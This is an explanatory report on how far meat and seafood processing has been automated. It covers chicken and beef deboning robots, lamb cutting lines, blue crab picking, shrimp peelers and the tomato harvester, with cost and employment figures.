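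The 10 percent result for the planned path is far below the accuracy of about 95 percent that The National Provisioner reported around 2016 for GTRI's technology in locating the shoulder joint and cutting around the bones. The earlier system presumably used force readings as well, whereas nothing corrected the planned path in the later test. Yang and colleagues also counted a cut as a failure if it removed any bone. Some of those failures were minor. The fragments weighed under 0.05 grams in 70 percent of cuts made with force readings, compared with 20 percent on the planned path.

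That is a large improvement, but a plant could not use it yet. If 30 percent of cuts left larger fragments, a plant processing 300,000 birds a day would have to find those fragments in about 90,000 birds, even counting only one shoulder per bird. The team also did not measure yield or speed on the real birds, although the federal project has targets for both. The robotics conference ICRA accepted the work for its 2026 meeting, so the learned cut was still a research result that year.

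Researchers expected more progress by now. Around 2014, The National Provisioner predicted that automated systems would soon recover more meat than people. In 2017, Doug Britton, who managed GTRI's agricultural programme, said there was "no doubt" that machines would match human yield at line speed, and he expected this within five to ten years, or by 2027 at the latest.

Limited funding may explain part of the delay. Georgia Tech's share of the federal grant was $2.1 million over four years, enough for a small team. The team's slow progress is weaker evidence that the problem is hard than slow progress by a large, well-funded team would be.

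### Working in the plant by headset

The federal project also plans to use robots before they are fully reliable. A worker, who may be far from the plant, sees inside it through a virtual-reality headset. In Hu's example, the task is to pick a bird out of a pile and put it on the line. The worker shows the robot where to approach the carcass, and the robot does the rest. This division is sensible because choosing a grip in a heap of slippery carcasses takes judgement, while the remaining motion is easier to repeat.

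It also addresses loading, which breast-deboning machines have left to people. Meyn's machine needs three workers to load it. According to Meat+Poultry, GTRI researchers were already working around 2019 on robots that could put the front halves of chickens on cones.

Hu and Subbiah hope that remote work will bring in people who can't or won't stand in a cold room, and let companies choose better locations for plants. According to the project record, the project also aims to collect human decisions and use them to improve the fully automatic system. Hu said that the worker would gradually work their way out of the job. Until then, the labour saved by the headset depends on how often the robot needs help. The system mostly moves the job to another building if every bird requires a decision, but it could save labour well before the robots can work alone if one person can look after several of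 them.

The team aimed for a proof of concept in which the robot at least matched a human worker's output. Success would automate the handling of whole carcasses but not the shoulder cut, a separate problem with a much smaller margin for error.

### Tyson's $1.3 billion programme

Das's *Tyson Foods To Spend $1.3bn To Automate Meat Plants* reports that Tyson Foods, the largest US meat company by sales, announced in December 2021 that it would spend $1.3 billion on automation over three years. About $500 million of that would go to deboning chicken. Tyson expected this to save labour equal to more than 2,000 jobs, or roughly $250,000 of investment per job.

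At Tyson's automation centre in Springdale, Arkansas, engineers adapted outside suppliers' robots to cold, wet plants rather than trying to invent most of the equipment themselves, according to Axios' *Robotics and AI offer something to chew on at Tyson Foods* (2023). The centre had a mock deboning line, but its director declined to show it to the reporter.

In November 2022, Tyson's chief executive, Donnie King, told investors that automation was moving faster than planned and that the company had made progress in deboning (Fortune, 2022). King said workers in difficult jobs were moving to open positions elsewhere in the company. But Bloomberg's *Tyson Is Eliminating Some ‘Difficult’ Jobs as Automation Ramps Up* (2022) noted that Tyson gave no estimate of how much its workforce had shrunk, "if at all".

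Tyson's plant in Forest, Mississippi, shows why it is hard to measure how many jobs automation saves. Tyson spent $90 million expanding the plant and installed automated deboning there. According to WATTAgNet's *Why Tyson embraces automation in poultry processing*, it also planned to add 320 jobs to the existing 1,250. The machines may well have reduced the labour needed per bird even as the plant needed more workers overall. Charlie Solomon, Tyson's head of poultry operations, said that automation had historically performed much worse than manual work but had recently become much better. As a buyer, Solomon had less reason than the machines' makers to overstate their performance, though Tyson had by then invested heavily in them.

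The clearest labour savings came from a plant that makes nuggets, strips and wings. *Meet the Robots Slicing Your Barbecue Ribs* (Thomas, Wall Street Journal, 2024) reports that Tyson's new $300 million plant in Danville, Virginia, could produce 20 to 30 percent more with 250 fewer people than a similar older plant in Arkansas. Robots sort bags of nuggets into boxes and stack the boxes on pallets, and automated conveyors and shelving handle the frozen stock. A bag of nuggets is somewhat floppy, but picking it up by the wrong corner doesn't reduce yield. The plant's success is therefore good evidence for automated packing but not much evidence about deboning.

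Tyson also closed older plants. One was a slaughter plant in Glen Allen, Virginia, where nearly 700 employees lost their jobs, according to Axios' *Tyson Foods launches tech at new Virginia plant* (2023). The whole site closed, so those losses can't be counted as jobs that deboning machines replaced.

It remains unclear whether the deboning machines delivered the savings promised in 2021, and Tyson's accounts do not settle the question. Tyson expected to reach $1 billion in annual savings a year early, according to Food Industry Executive's *Tyson Foods reports fourth quarter and fiscal 2022 results* (2022), but that programme combined automation with digital tools and general improvements in operations. The chicken business recovered strongly in fiscal 2024, which King credited to cheaper grain, better hatching and survival of chicks, and more efficient plants, according to Petfood Industry's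 *Tyson Foods chicken business rebounded in FY 2024*. Tyson was evidently satisfied enough to continue, since Food Dive reported in November 2024 that the company was looking for a site for its next highly automated plant.

### Employment in US poultry plants

National figures show no large fall in the number of people the industry needs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Manufacturing* series puts poultry processing employment at 161,400 in 1987 and 246,000 in 2002. Employment fell to 221,300 by 2013, then returned to 246,000 in 2024.

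Automation can save labour while employment stays level if plants produce more, as happened in the earlier part of the period. Output per worker doubled between 1987 and 2006, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Output per Worker for Manufacturing*. It then rose only about 3 percent by 2022, even as breast machines improved and Tyson began its programme.

The series jumps by 19 percent in 2023, and changes in prices or in the mix of products seem more likely than a sudden advance in automation to explain most of the jump. Employment also rose, so the two series together imply that the industry's output grew by about a quarter that year. But the US slaughters around nine billion chickens a year, and NCC Washington Report puts the increase over the entire decade to 2024 at only 780 million.

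These statistics are too broad to isolate deboning. They cover everyone from workers who hang live birds to those who pack nuggets, and Tyson's 2,000 jobs would be less than one percent of the total. Demand for boneless meat has also grown, so plants do more deboning per bird. Still, if machines had replaced most of the people on US cone lines, total hours would probably show some sign of it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hours Worked for Manufacturing* lists 495 million hours for 2025, slightly more than in 2002 and within 2 percent of the 2019 peak.

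## How far have beef, lamb and pork cutting been automated?

Automation has advanced further in pork and lamb plants than in beef plants. According to Teagasc, Ireland's agricultural research agency, beef plants still rely heavily on skilled manual labour to quarter the carcass, divide it into primals (large sections such as the loin), bone it and trim it.

### Why beef came last

A side of beef (half a carcass) can weigh over 150 kg, and a machine has to move it and hold it still before it can cut accurately. Cattle also vary greatly in size, which Ambrook gives as one reason beef is the least automated meat.

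When the Australian processor Teys invited companies around the world to bid for a beef-boning project, only Scott Automation of New Zealand showed any interest, although many of the companies approached had already automated pork, poultry or seafood plants. *Leap4Beef* (Taylor, Johnston and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to the variable shape of the carcasses and the many ways customers want them cut.

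Plants separate the striploin, which provides sirloin steaks, from the neighbouring cube roll, or rib-eye, at different ribs for different customers. A misplaced cut also costs more on some animals than on others. At a plant in Kilcoy, Queensland, cube roll from cattle that had spent a long time on grain was worth about A$66 a kilogram in 2024, compared with A$22 for cattle that had spent a short time on grain.

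A beef carcass is worth far more than a lamb carcass, so processors have more to gain from cutting it accurately. Lack of demand is therefore a poor explanation for why beef has lagged behind lamb and pork in automation.

### Pork

Pigs are smaller and more uniform than cattle, but they still vary too much for easy automation. Henrik Andersen, technical director of the Danish pork company Danish Crown, told Just Food that the level of automation in meat was "actually quite low" compared with many other industries. He said the company was at least doubling its budget for replacing manual labour with robots.

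Danish Crown's workers still lifted pieces of pig by hand, even though the industry was highly mechanised. Euromeatnews' *Danish Crown investment in robots to remove heavy lifting at slaughterhouses* describes a robot in South Jutland that can handle every part of the pig and spares workers many of the heaviest lifts. The company planned to install similar robots in all its Danish pig slaughterhouses by 2026, at a cost of at least 100 million (presumably kroner).

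American pork plants have also automated individual jobs. Smithfield, the largest US pork processor, has installed rib-pulling machines that its officials said leave less meat on the bone. The company aimed to use automation to reassign about 500 of its roughly 35,000 employees (1.4 percent) each year.

### Lamb lines guided by X-ray

Researchers have worked on robots for skilled meat cutting since the early 1980s. Lamb is probably their clearest success, and much of the work took place in Australia and New Zealand. Scott and Meat & Livestock Australia (MLA), an industry research and marketing body, began working together in 2002. *Quantifying the opportunities for beef industry automation and productivity value proposition* (Beker, Bryan and colleagues, 2018) describes five stages of the programme, which MLA calls LEAP.

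| Stage | Task | Result by 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP II | Bone the hindquarter with a knife on a robot arm | Prototype abandoned |
| LEAP III | Cut the carcass into three sections, guided by X-ray | In commercial use since December 2011 |
| LEAP IV | Divide the middle section into racks, loins and other cuts | Most widely adopted stage |
| LEAP V | Saw up the forequarter with the bones still in | A few installations, with limited success |
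| LEAP VI | Bone the forequarter | Concepts only, no prototype |

All three machines that cut through the carcass with the bones in reached the market, but neither attempt to take meat off the bone did. Beker and colleagues call LEAP II over-ambitious and explain that LEAP III's simple sawing motions made it much easier to introduce.

This distinction is easy to miss because the industry calls the whole programme "lamb boning automation". Scott's automated boning room handles up to 12 carcasses a minute, but the cuts it produces still contain bones, so it does a different task from the chicken-shoulder robot.

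Even the successful stages took years. Scott introduced the first LEAP III prototype in 2006 and retired it in 2009 after finding several problems. The Australian Lamb Company then began using an improved version in regular production, nearly ten years after Scott and MLA began their collaboration.

Processors adopted the technology fairly quickly after that. Food Processing's *Beef boning robot could reduce costs for red meat processors* (2019) quotes MLA's managing director, Jason Strong, as saying that it handled more than 40 percent of the throughput of large lamb processors. Strong expected installations already on the way to raise this to 71 percent, and estimated that the technology added more than A$6 to the value of each carcass. MLA helped develop the machines, so it is not a neutral source, but competing processors are unlikely to have kept buying equipment that lost them money.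 Beker and colleagues also found that earlier lamb systems had raised throughput by up to 28 percent without additional labour.

The Brazilian company JBS, the world's largest meat producer, bought the machines and also acquired a controlling share of their maker, Scott. The late 2015 share deal was valued at $41 million, according to Business Insider's *The world's biggest meat producer is planning to test out robot butchers*. JBS planned to try the lamb machines in its US plants and to work with Scott on robots for beef and pork.

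### How a scan becomes a cut

The lamb line starts with an X-ray of the whole carcass. Software finds landmarks on the skeleton, such as particular ribs, and uses them to choose where to cut. The machine then clamps the carcass and cuts there. The X-ray doesn't show depth, but this hardly matters because the saw passes right through the carcass.

Software can learn to find the landmarks from hand-marked examples. McCrorie and Maunsell (2024) report in *LEAP 4 Beef Automated Cutting Systems* that an earlier Scott program marked ribs on X-ray images with 99 percent accuracy after training on about 3,000 examples.

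A cut that follows the surface of a bone needs more information, which CT scanners provide by combining X-rays taken from many angles into a three-dimensional model. Software can then trace the bone through the meat and plan the blade's path in three dimensions. But the machine has to hold the meat rigidly all the way from the scanner to the saw.

### The beef boning project

Teys and MLA started the Leap4Beef programme in 2018 to apply lessons from lamb automation to beef. In July 2019 they announced a budget of up to A$32.4 million over five years. Condon (2019) reported that the money would come from Teys, the federal government and the Australian Meat Processor Corporation (AMPC), an industry research body. The partners, who included Rapiscan, a maker of airport baggage scanners, planned a research room at Teys' plant near Rockhampton in Queensland.

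Scott signed an A$18 million contract in November 2021 to design, build and commission the system, according to *Scott Technology signs $18.9m deal for world-first automated beef-boning system* (Kennedy, 2021). The system was supposed to process 400 sides an hour. The partners had originally wanted separate modules that plants could buy one at a time, covering as many as possible of the 12 main cuts on a side of beef.

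By February 2023, Teys had decided to stop leading the programme, and the partners still had no commercial machine. Taylor and colleagues trace much of the trouble to Scott's early decision to remove the chine, or backbone, with a robot-driven bandsaw guided by a CT scan. Beef spines are stiff, curved and twisted, so the team had to work out how to straighten and clamp each one before scanning it. The clamps went through the scanner with the meat and spoiled the image. In one scan the chine was clear, but the boundary between rib and meat disappeared in the middle of the side.

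The bandsaw also could not reach the chine until the leg, shoulder, brisket, rib cage and flank had been removed, so the team planned to automate the middle of the carcass last, even though it accounted for 84 percent of the expected financial benefit. The engineers had thought of another way to remove the chine that might have needed neither the CT scan nor the straightening, but they never tested it.

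Taylor and colleagues blame the contract, which set a delivery date and a line speed before anyone knew what would work. The second stage was due only 12 months after the preliminary research. This is plausible, because the lamb programme had gone through years of failed versions. But Taylor and colleagues came from Teys and from Greenleaf Enterprises, the consultancy that designed the project's research method, so they had some reason to fault the deadlines rather than the method. More time would have let the team try other approaches, but they would still have had to deal with curved spines and poor scans.

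### Cutting the backbone from a striploin

Scott, MLA and AMPC then tried a much smaller project at JBS's Brooklyn plant in Australia. They automated one cut, removing the chine from the striploin, and used ordinary cameras instead of the CT scanner. McCrorie and Maunsell, who work for Scott, describe the process.

1. A worker loads the loin into clamps.
2. Cameras photograph the two ends of the loin.
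3. A neural network, trained on images that people had marked by hand, predicts where a skilled operator would cut.
4. Software converts the positions in the images into coordinates for the robot.
5. The robot moves a bandsaw through the loin in a straight line from one end to the other.

The saw has to cut close to the backbone to avoid leaving saleable meat on it, but if it cuts too close, small pieces of bone stay joined together and somebody has to redo the cut. A less consistent saw needs a larger safety margin, which wastes meat. When McCrorie and Maunsell set the same limit on botched cuts for the robot and the plant's workers, the robot left an average of 1.0 to 1.4 mm more meat on the bone.

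A slice of striploin 1 mm thick weighs about 29 grams and was worth A$0.72. The robot therefore wasted roughly A$0.72 to A$1.01 of meat on each loin. Replacing four skilled saw operators with lower-paid labourers could have saved up to A$160,000 a year, or about A$0.42 a loin across the 384,000 sides the plant processed annually. On these figures, the plant would have lost money by using the robot even if the machine had been free.

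According to notes from a demonstration in April 2024, the plant did not use the robot continuously because the robot did not perform as well as a person. This assessment is more credible because JBS controls Scott and would have benefited from a success.

McCrorie and Maunsell list several advantages of human operators, who could feel the bone during the cut, follow a curve and make a second cut if the first went wrong. Workers at the plant found a curved path noticeably more accurate when the loin had ribs attached.

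Scott improved the cameras and allowed the robot to follow more flexible paths. AMPC's *LEAP4Beef* (2025) reports that a later trial on 714 striploins found a small gain in yield over manual cutting, worth an estimated A$1.44 a head. Accuracy had improved a lot in about a year, but speed was now the main obstacle. GrowAG's *LEAP4Beef*, a project description, reports that the robot matched the plant's best operator but took about two minutes per striploin. A worker at one of the plant's saws handled about 50 an hour, or one every 72 seconds. The plant used the robot only sporadically, and the next project aimed to cut its time to about one minute per striploin.

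Similar machines for other parts of the backbone were less advanced. In June 2025 AMPC had a test rig for the cube roll and another for the chuck, at the shoulder end. Both used a circular saw.

### Scribing at Kilcoy

Another Australian company, Intelligent Robotics, has had more success with beef by automating an easier job called scribing, the first step in breaking down a chilled side. In manual scribing, a worker uses a powered saw to make four long cuts, two across the side and two along it, which mark the boundaries between the valuable sections. People then cut along those lines with knives to separate the meat.

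At Kilcoy Global Foods' plant, two robot arms now make the cuts. A 3D camera captures the shape of each side, and software finds where the saws should go. Ali (2025), in *KPC Scribing Project*, reports an average accuracy within 1.5 mm at the plant's normal line speed, against a target of 5 mm. The system was available more than 96 percent of the time, which would mean up to 19 minutes of downtime in an eight-hour shift. Ali says most interruptions were minor, such as changing a blade.

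This system is in regular production use. AMPC's *Pushing the Boundaries of Beef Scribing Technology* reports two years of operation and more than a million head of cattle processed. Beef Central's *AI-driven beef scribing tech trialled at two processing plants* (2026) reported in February that a second system had been running for nine months at Australian Meat Group's plant in Cootamundra, New South Wales, halfway through an 18-month trial.

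The financial case is also strong. *Cost Benefit Analysis* (Bryan, Teese and Green, 2024) compared the robots with manual scribing at Kilcoy and estimated a net benefit of A$4.92 to A$5.19 a head. The plant handles 482,500 cattle a year, so the system would recover its estimated A$3.05 million cost in about 14 months. That estimate is the manufacturer's "ex-works" price, which normally excludes delivery and installation, so the true payback period is probably somewhat longer.

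More than 90 percent of the gross benefit at Kilcoy came from better yield. The robots saved only one worker per shift, worth 46 cents a head. In chicken plants, by contrast, machines have often saved labour but recovered less meat. A worker pushing a heavy saw along a side of beef finds it hard to stay within a few millimetres of a line all day, but robots are good at this once a camera has found the line.

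Scribing also avoids the hardest parts of butchery, since the robot doesn't have to pull muscles apart, feel its way around a joint or pick up what it has cut. Bryan and colleagues note that the plant gets the full benefit only if its boners follow the more accurate lines.

Cargill has spent $24 million on new technology at its beef plant in Fort Morgan, Colorado, which processes 4,000 cattle a day. But PerishableNews' *How $24M in New Technology is Helping Beef Giant Cargill* (2025) describes industrial cattle slaughter as "still a hands-on job". Cargill's executives expected a new AI tool to make that work easier for employees.

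### Which jobs would save the most labour?

*Scoping processor and change management requirements in beef cutting control* (Khodabandehloo, 2019) ranked the jobs in a beef plant, based on visits to major Australian plants and conversations with their managers. Equipment suppliers advised on how soon each job could be automated, and the longest category was "4–6 years or beyond". The table shows some of the results for a plant processing 60 cattle an hour.

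| Task | Priority | Expected wait from 2019 | Staff saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scribing and pre-cutting | High | 1–4 years | 2–3 |
| Removing the chine | High | 2–6 years or more | 4–8 |
| Separating rib bones | High | 2–4 years | 2–6 |
| Boning front and back legs | High | 2–4 years | 4–8 |
| Separating primals | High | 4–6 years or more | 8–10 |
| Pulling muscles | High | 4–6 years or more | 12–20 |
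| General meat handling | High | 4–6 years or more | 6–12 |
| Bagging and vacuum packing | Medium | 2–4 years | 16–24 |

Automated scribing arrived roughly on schedule, but it saved one person per shift at Kilcoy instead of two or three, even though the plant processes about 91 cattle an hour. Automated chine removal was still a prototype in 2025, near the end of the expected range.

The forecast for leg boning looks especially optimistic. Only three months earlier, Beker and colleagues had predicted that it would be automated between 2030 and 2035, and had said that no automated system of the time could bone a leg. The two reports, written for the same industry, differ by about a decade on one of its most important jobs. Beker and colleagues had taken account of the failed lamb-boning robot in their longer estimate.

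The list also shows why a profitable robot can have so little effect on employment. Khodabandehloo's figures for all the boning-room tasks add up to between 65 and 114 workers, and scribing accounts for only two or three. The largest groups pull muscles from the carcass, handle meat and put it in bags. These jobs mostly involve grasping and moving soft, heavy pieces rather than placing a cut accurately, so a better scan would do little to automate them.

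### The A$30 estimate

In 2018, Beker and colleagues estimated a net benefit of about A$13 to A$16 a head from automating only two steps of beef boning, scribing and chine removal. In a 2019 announcement, Strong put the benefit of automated beef boning at A$30 a head or more, with about 40 percent going to farmers. In 2023, Taylor and colleagues gave a range of A$29 to A$65 for a successful programme.

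These are forecasts of what accurate machines would be worth if they were built. The industry has not always made that clear. *Beef Automation Step Closer*, Scott Automation and Robotics' announcement of the Brooklyn project, said that the earlier work with Teys had "demonstrated" a benefit of A$29 a head, although at that stage Leap4Beef had produced early prototypes but no commercial installation.

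The results so far are much smaller. Kilcoy's robots, which came from a separate project, deliver about A$5 a head. The Brooklyn robot might add A$1.44 if it became fast enough for everyday use, but Beker and colleagues had expected A$3.80 from the same cut. Together, the two gains would total about A$6.50 a head, roughly a fifth of the 2019 estimate.

But Kilcoy's scribing robots appear to have at least met the forecast. Before Kilcoy installed them, Greenleaf predicted that better accuracy would be worth A$3.25 to A$4.50 a head. Its later study put the gain at about A$5. Both figures come from Greenleaf, and changes in meat prices may account for some of the difference.

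Scott expects most of the larger benefit is still to come. In *The Future of Red Meat Processing*, Stanford, one of Scott's sales managers, values the gain from the chosen beef cuts at more than A$27 a head. The presentation's timeline, which starts in 2025, forecast that the first modules would be on sale within 12 to 14 months, followed by two or three more over two to three years.

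## When have food machines avoided copying the human hand?

Many of the machines that have succeeded in food plants do not copy the motions of the human hand, unlike a deboning robot, which moves a knife roughly as a worker would.

A company can use a different physical process, such as shaking a crab until the meat falls out. It can change the raw material, as California's tomato growers did when they planted varieties bred for a mechanical harvester. Or it can change the product, for example by selling crab cakes instead of whole lumps of crab. When none of these works, companies often send the food to people who will do the job for lower wages. That may cut the price as much as a machine would, but people still do the work by hand.

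### Blue crab

The most valuable meat in a blue crab is the jumbo lump, a pair of large pieces in the body cavity. Smaller chambers with walls of shell and cartilage hold the rest of the body meat. A good picker slices off the legs and back and lifts out both lumps within seconds.

In 1961, Congress extended the minimum wage to crab pickers, some of whom had been earning barely 50 cents an hour, and paid for research into machines that might keep the plants in business. *Mechanizing the Blue Crab Industry* (Lee, Knobl and Deady, 1963) describes the first result, a survey of more than 60 plants by a private research company. The company recommended four machines, one to remove the back shell and clean the body, and three to pick the lump meat, the remaining body meat and the claws. It judged that 70 percent of the managers it interviewed were ready to replace hand picking. It expected the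 lump picker to be the most complex machine and probably the most expensive, so it left that one until last.

Plants could already buy a claw picker, the Harris machine. It breaks up the claws in a hammer mill and drops the pieces into salt water, where the meat floats and the shell sinks. According to Lee and colleagues, the meat was too finely shredded to compete with hand-picked meat, and washing out the salt reportedly removed most of the delicate flavour. Later research at Virginia Tech suggests that the flavour loss was avoidable. In *Development of Alternative Crab Claw Processing Systems to Minimize Environmental Impact*, Benning found that corn syrup solutions separated about as much meat as salt water did and improved the taste, although they made the wastewater more polluting in one respect.

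Lee and Sanford (1964), in *Crab Industry of Chesapeake Bay and the South*, thought the industry was in "the initial stage of a fundamental change" from hand to machine. By the end of 1964, the contractor had built a machine that was expected to clean about one crab a second once perfected. It had also built and successfully tested a model of the lump picker.

That success evidently did not lead to a machine that plants could use. A 1987 US patent, *Crab Picking Machine*, described a machine that would remove all the usable body meat in large lumps with essentially three operations. But when the University of Maryland began a new project in 2017, *Crab Automation Machinery*, the project summary from Maryland Industrial Partnerships, stated that no machine had yet been able to pick jumbo lump.

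The best-known attempt was the Quik Pik, which three Maryland crab packers invented in 1973, according to the food site Moveable Feast. Spiegel (2018), in *Looking for Packaged Blue Crab?*, describes it as a failure that left too many shell fragments in the meat and ended up in a museum. But at least one plant kept using such a machine for decades. Faunce (2005), in *The Whole Crab*, visited the J.M. Clayton Company in Cambridge, Maryland, whose picking machine dated from the 1970s. It was almost certainly a Quik Pik, since one of the inventors belonged to the family that owns the company. Steam softened the crabs, then a device like an airbag shook them violently for a second or two until the meat came out. Workers checked the meat for shell as it passed on a belt.

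The machine could produce 2,200 pounds of meat a day. Clayton required each picker to produce at least 18 pounds, and the best produced 50, so the machine did the work of at least 44 pickers. But the shaking broke up the lumps, and Faunce's prices show how much that mattered.

| Crabmeat at Clayton in 2005 | Price per pound | How the plant produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Jumbo lump | $23 | By hand |
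| Lump (half lump, half smaller pieces) | $18 | By hand |
| Special (small pieces and flakes) | $13 | By hand or in the shaking machine |
| Claw meat | $10 | In the Harris machine |

Clayton paid its pickers $2.25 a pound. Every pound of jumbo lump that the machine broke into flakes lost $10 of its value. If more than about 23 percent of a batch would otherwise have sold as jumbo lump, the machine would have lost the plant money even if it had cost nothing to run. Clayton therefore used it when the catch was too large for its 50 pickers.

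### The Maryland robot

In the 2017 project, Yang Tao's laboratory at the University of Maryland worked with a company owned by Jack Brooks, one of J.M. Clayton's owners. The main goal was to remove the jumbo lump, and the second was to match hand pickers on the quality and yield of the other body meat. *Vision-Guided Robotics for Blue Crabmeat Picking Automation* (Tao, 2020) describes a line of machines that would take each crab apart in stages.

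1. A camera photographs the crab on a conveyor, and a laser measures its height.
2. Software finds the two knuckles at the back fins. The distance between them indicates the crab's size and the position of the cartilage.
3. A cutter follows a path fitted to that crab, removing the legs and exposing the jumbo lump.
4. A high-pressure water jet removes the cartilage that closes off the smaller chambers.
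5. Another station takes out the meat.

In *Convolutional neural network guided blue crab knuckle detection*, Wang, Vinson and colleagues (2018) chose the knuckles as a guide because they indicate which way the crab is facing and where the meat lies. The knuckles were difficult to find in a photograph because they are small. Tao's later software labelled 98.4 percent of pixels correctly in 50 test images, but that figure doesn't measure how much meat the cutters would waste or how many lumps would stay whole.

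The line was designed around a camera station that could handle 30 crabs a minute, and Tao hoped to raise productivity about fifteenfold. By February 2020 the team had built and demonstrated cutting equipment, but the station for removing the meat was still to be designed.

The laboratory then turned to copying the pickers' hands for that last step. Tao Lab's *Crab Picking Automation* (2024) describes a robot, still in development, that learns from skilled workers. Lasers and high-speed cameras track the workers' wrist movements, and people demonstrate the task with a lightweight replica of the robot that records images and touch. The robot is meant to scoop out the jumbo lump with one tool and brush out the chambers with another. A water jet can replace the knife, but the team has not found a substitute for the careful scooping that keeps the lump whole.

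The group has also worked on an earlier step. *CrabFormer* (Ali, Sadrieh and colleagues, 2026) presents software that finds individual crabs in a pile and estimates which way they are facing, so that a robot can load them onto the line. More than sixty years after the government survey, loading crabs and removing the lumps are both still research problems.

### Shrimp

Shrimp canners had much more success. They peeled by hand until 1949, when the LaPeyre family made a peeling machine available on the Gulf Coast. The machine cut costs so much that canners there needed one to stay in business, and all of them eventually leased it, according to Judge Hunter's federal appeals court opinion in *Emile M. Lapeyre et al. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1966).

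*Gulf States Shrimp Canning Industry* (Sanford and Lee, 1963) describes a machine that peels shrimp without having to locate each one or grip it as a person would. Shrimp slide down a slope of rubber-covered rollers that turn back and forth, while mechanical fingers rise and fall to press the shrimp gently against the rubber. The rollers help pull the head and shell away from the softer meat, and running water carries the shrimp to the bottom. Other machines then scrub off loose bits and remove the vein.

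Shrimp also had to be aged before machine peeling. The meat of fresh shrimp clings to the shell, so plants in Alaska kept them on ice for 40 to 48 hours first. Collins (1960), in *Processing and Quality Studies of Shrimp Held in Refrigerated Sea Water*, found that shrimp held for only 18 hours in chilled brine were easy to peel by hand but not by machine. Plants still age shrimp for this reason, and Dang, Gringer and colleagues (2018), in *Emerging and potential technologies for facilitating shrimp peeling*, warn that aging them for several days puts quality and safety at risk.

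The water also washes some nitrogen, a rough measure of protein, out of the meat. Collins found that shrimp that had spent 40 hours in brine contained 3.0 percent nitrogen when peeled by hand and 2.6 percent when peeled by machine. Water soaking into the meat explained only part of the difference.

Canners accepted the loss because the machine peeled small shrimp so cheaply. A worker takes about as long to peel a tiny shrimp as a large one, so a pound of tiny shrimp takes far more labour, but the machine peels both at the same cost. The LaPeyres based their rent on this difference. They charged Gulf canners 55 cents for every 100 cycles of the rollers, and from 1956 they charged $1.10 in the Pacific Northwest, where the shrimp were about half the size. Northwestern canners leased the machines anyway, which is good evidence that the machines saved a lot of labour. The court upheld an order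 that ended the double rate. Collins thought Alaska could not have produced its small shrimp on a large scale without the machine.

In *Handling and Packing of Frozen Breaded Shrimp*, Lee and Sanford (1963) found that some plants still peeled larger shrimp and premium products by hand, although peeling machines had been available for 14 years.

Low wages are another reason people still peel shrimp by hand. An executive at Laitram, which makes shrimp peelers, told Manufacturing Today (2025) that the farmed-shrimp industry, which produces around ten billion pounds a year, was still at a "pre-industrialization phase". The executive said Laitram's new machines could match the quality of hand peeling and that the company was starting to sell them in Ecuador and India. This is a sales claim, but it suggests that even the manufacturer thinks the older machines fell short on quality.

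### Meat left on the shell

Machines can also recover meat that pickers leave behind. In the early 1970s, a US government laboratory in Seattle tested an industrial centrifuge designed for materials such as gravel. Tretsven's *The Separation of Crab Meat from Shell & Tendon* describes chopping up leftover Dungeness crab shell and feeding it into the machine in saturated brine. Spinning separates the pieces by density much faster than a still tank does. The shell came out at one end, and the brine carried the meat out to a screen.

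The recovered meat weighed 14 to 20 percent as much as the scrap. It was flaky and dark, and in most trials the centrifuge left it shredded and too salty. Tretsven thought its best use was in products such as crab cakes, mixed with larger pieces. A plant with 20 pickers might recover 1,800 pounds a day, worth about $1,400 even at half the price of hand-picked meat. These were laboratory trials, and a centrifuge built for crab was still undergoing tests in Massachusetts.

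At J.M. Clayton in 2005, a machine from the German company Baader did a similar job, turning legs and picked-over shells into a paste for soups and fillings. Such machines get more food from each crab, but they don't replace the pickers, who have already taken the best meat.

### The tomato bred for a machine

Crab processors have to work with whatever crabs the boats bring in, but tomato growers could change their crop. In the 1940s, Jack Hanna, a plant breeder at the University of California, Davis, began developing a tomato that a machine could harvest, and the engineer Coby Lorenzen later led the design of the harvester.

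Hand pickers go through a field several times, taking the ripe fruit each time. Lorenzen's harvester cut off the whole plant and shook it, so it could harvest each plant only once. Hanna therefore needed tomatoes that ripened at about the same time, came off the vine easily and were firm enough to survive the shaking. Workers rode on the harvester to sort the fruit, so the machine did not need to recognise a ripe tomato.

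Growers had little reason to switch to machines while the bracero programme supplied them with Mexican farm workers. The programme expired at the end of 1964, a year in which machines harvested only about 4 percent of California's processing tomatoes. By 1968 they harvested about 95 percent. A machine that avoids copying the hand can therefore spread through an industry within a few years, but this one followed about two decades of breeding and engineering.

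It also depended on canneries turning the tomatoes into paste, sauce and other products in which a bruise or a tough skin hardly matters. Growers still picked most fresh-market tomatoes by hand.

### Moving the work overseas

Crab companies in Newfoundland once extracted the meat by hand in local plants. When this became too expensive, many began shipping the crab overseas for extraction. SeafoodSource's *Canadian processors embrace new crab butchering robot* (2017) describes a robot meant to bring the work back. It operates inside a plastic chamber about the size of a shipping container and uses a blade to cut crabs in half or remove their legs.

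The average worker in Canadian seafood processing was about 55, and young people were not replacing those who retired. Developers of a crab-butchering robot hoped it would let plants sell meat for a higher price than crab sections in the shell. But cutting off a leg is much easier than getting the meat out of it whole. The robot automates only the butchering, so plants still need a way to extract the meat.

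In Maryland, crab picking moved abroad. Chesapeake Quarterly's *Crab Processors Get High Tech* reports that cheap foreign crabmeat began flooding into the United States in the late 1980s, when Maryland had more than 50 processing plants. Only about 25 survived. Saving Seafood (2026) reports that almost all the pasteurised crabmeat sold in shops and restaurants in Maryland and beyond now comes from Southeast Asia and Latin America. No machine could pick jumbo lump, so people must have picked the imported lumps too.

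The surviving Maryland plants brought in workers instead, mainly women from Mexico on temporary visas. Spiegel reports that a 2018 visa lottery left 40 percent of processing plants on the state's Eastern Shore without any pickers. Consumers in rich countries may notice little difference between a machine and cheap foreign labour until a visa rule or an import restriction cuts off that labour.

Cheap labour also weakens the case for developing a machine. Chesapeake Quarterly questions whether Maryland's small family companies could afford robots, and notes that many are proud to sell hand-picked crab. Lump picking has therefore long gone unautomated because the industry is small and poor as well as because the task is difficult.

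### When the piece has to stay whole

In most of these cases, avoiding the hand's method worked where buyers would accept a lower grade or an altered form, such as canned shrimp, tomato paste or shredded claw meat, but failed where the price depended on an intact piece, as with jumbo lump crabmeat. Shaking, crushing or floating food in bulk is cheap because the machine doesn't treat each item individually, which also means it can't do much to keep any one piece intact.

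Accepting small pieces is not enough if the machine can't handle the raw material. A British advisory note from the early 1970s, republished by the FAO, reports that one roller machine could peel as many deepwater shrimp as 16 people, but that plants still normally peeled the smaller brown and pink shrimp from inshore waters by hand.

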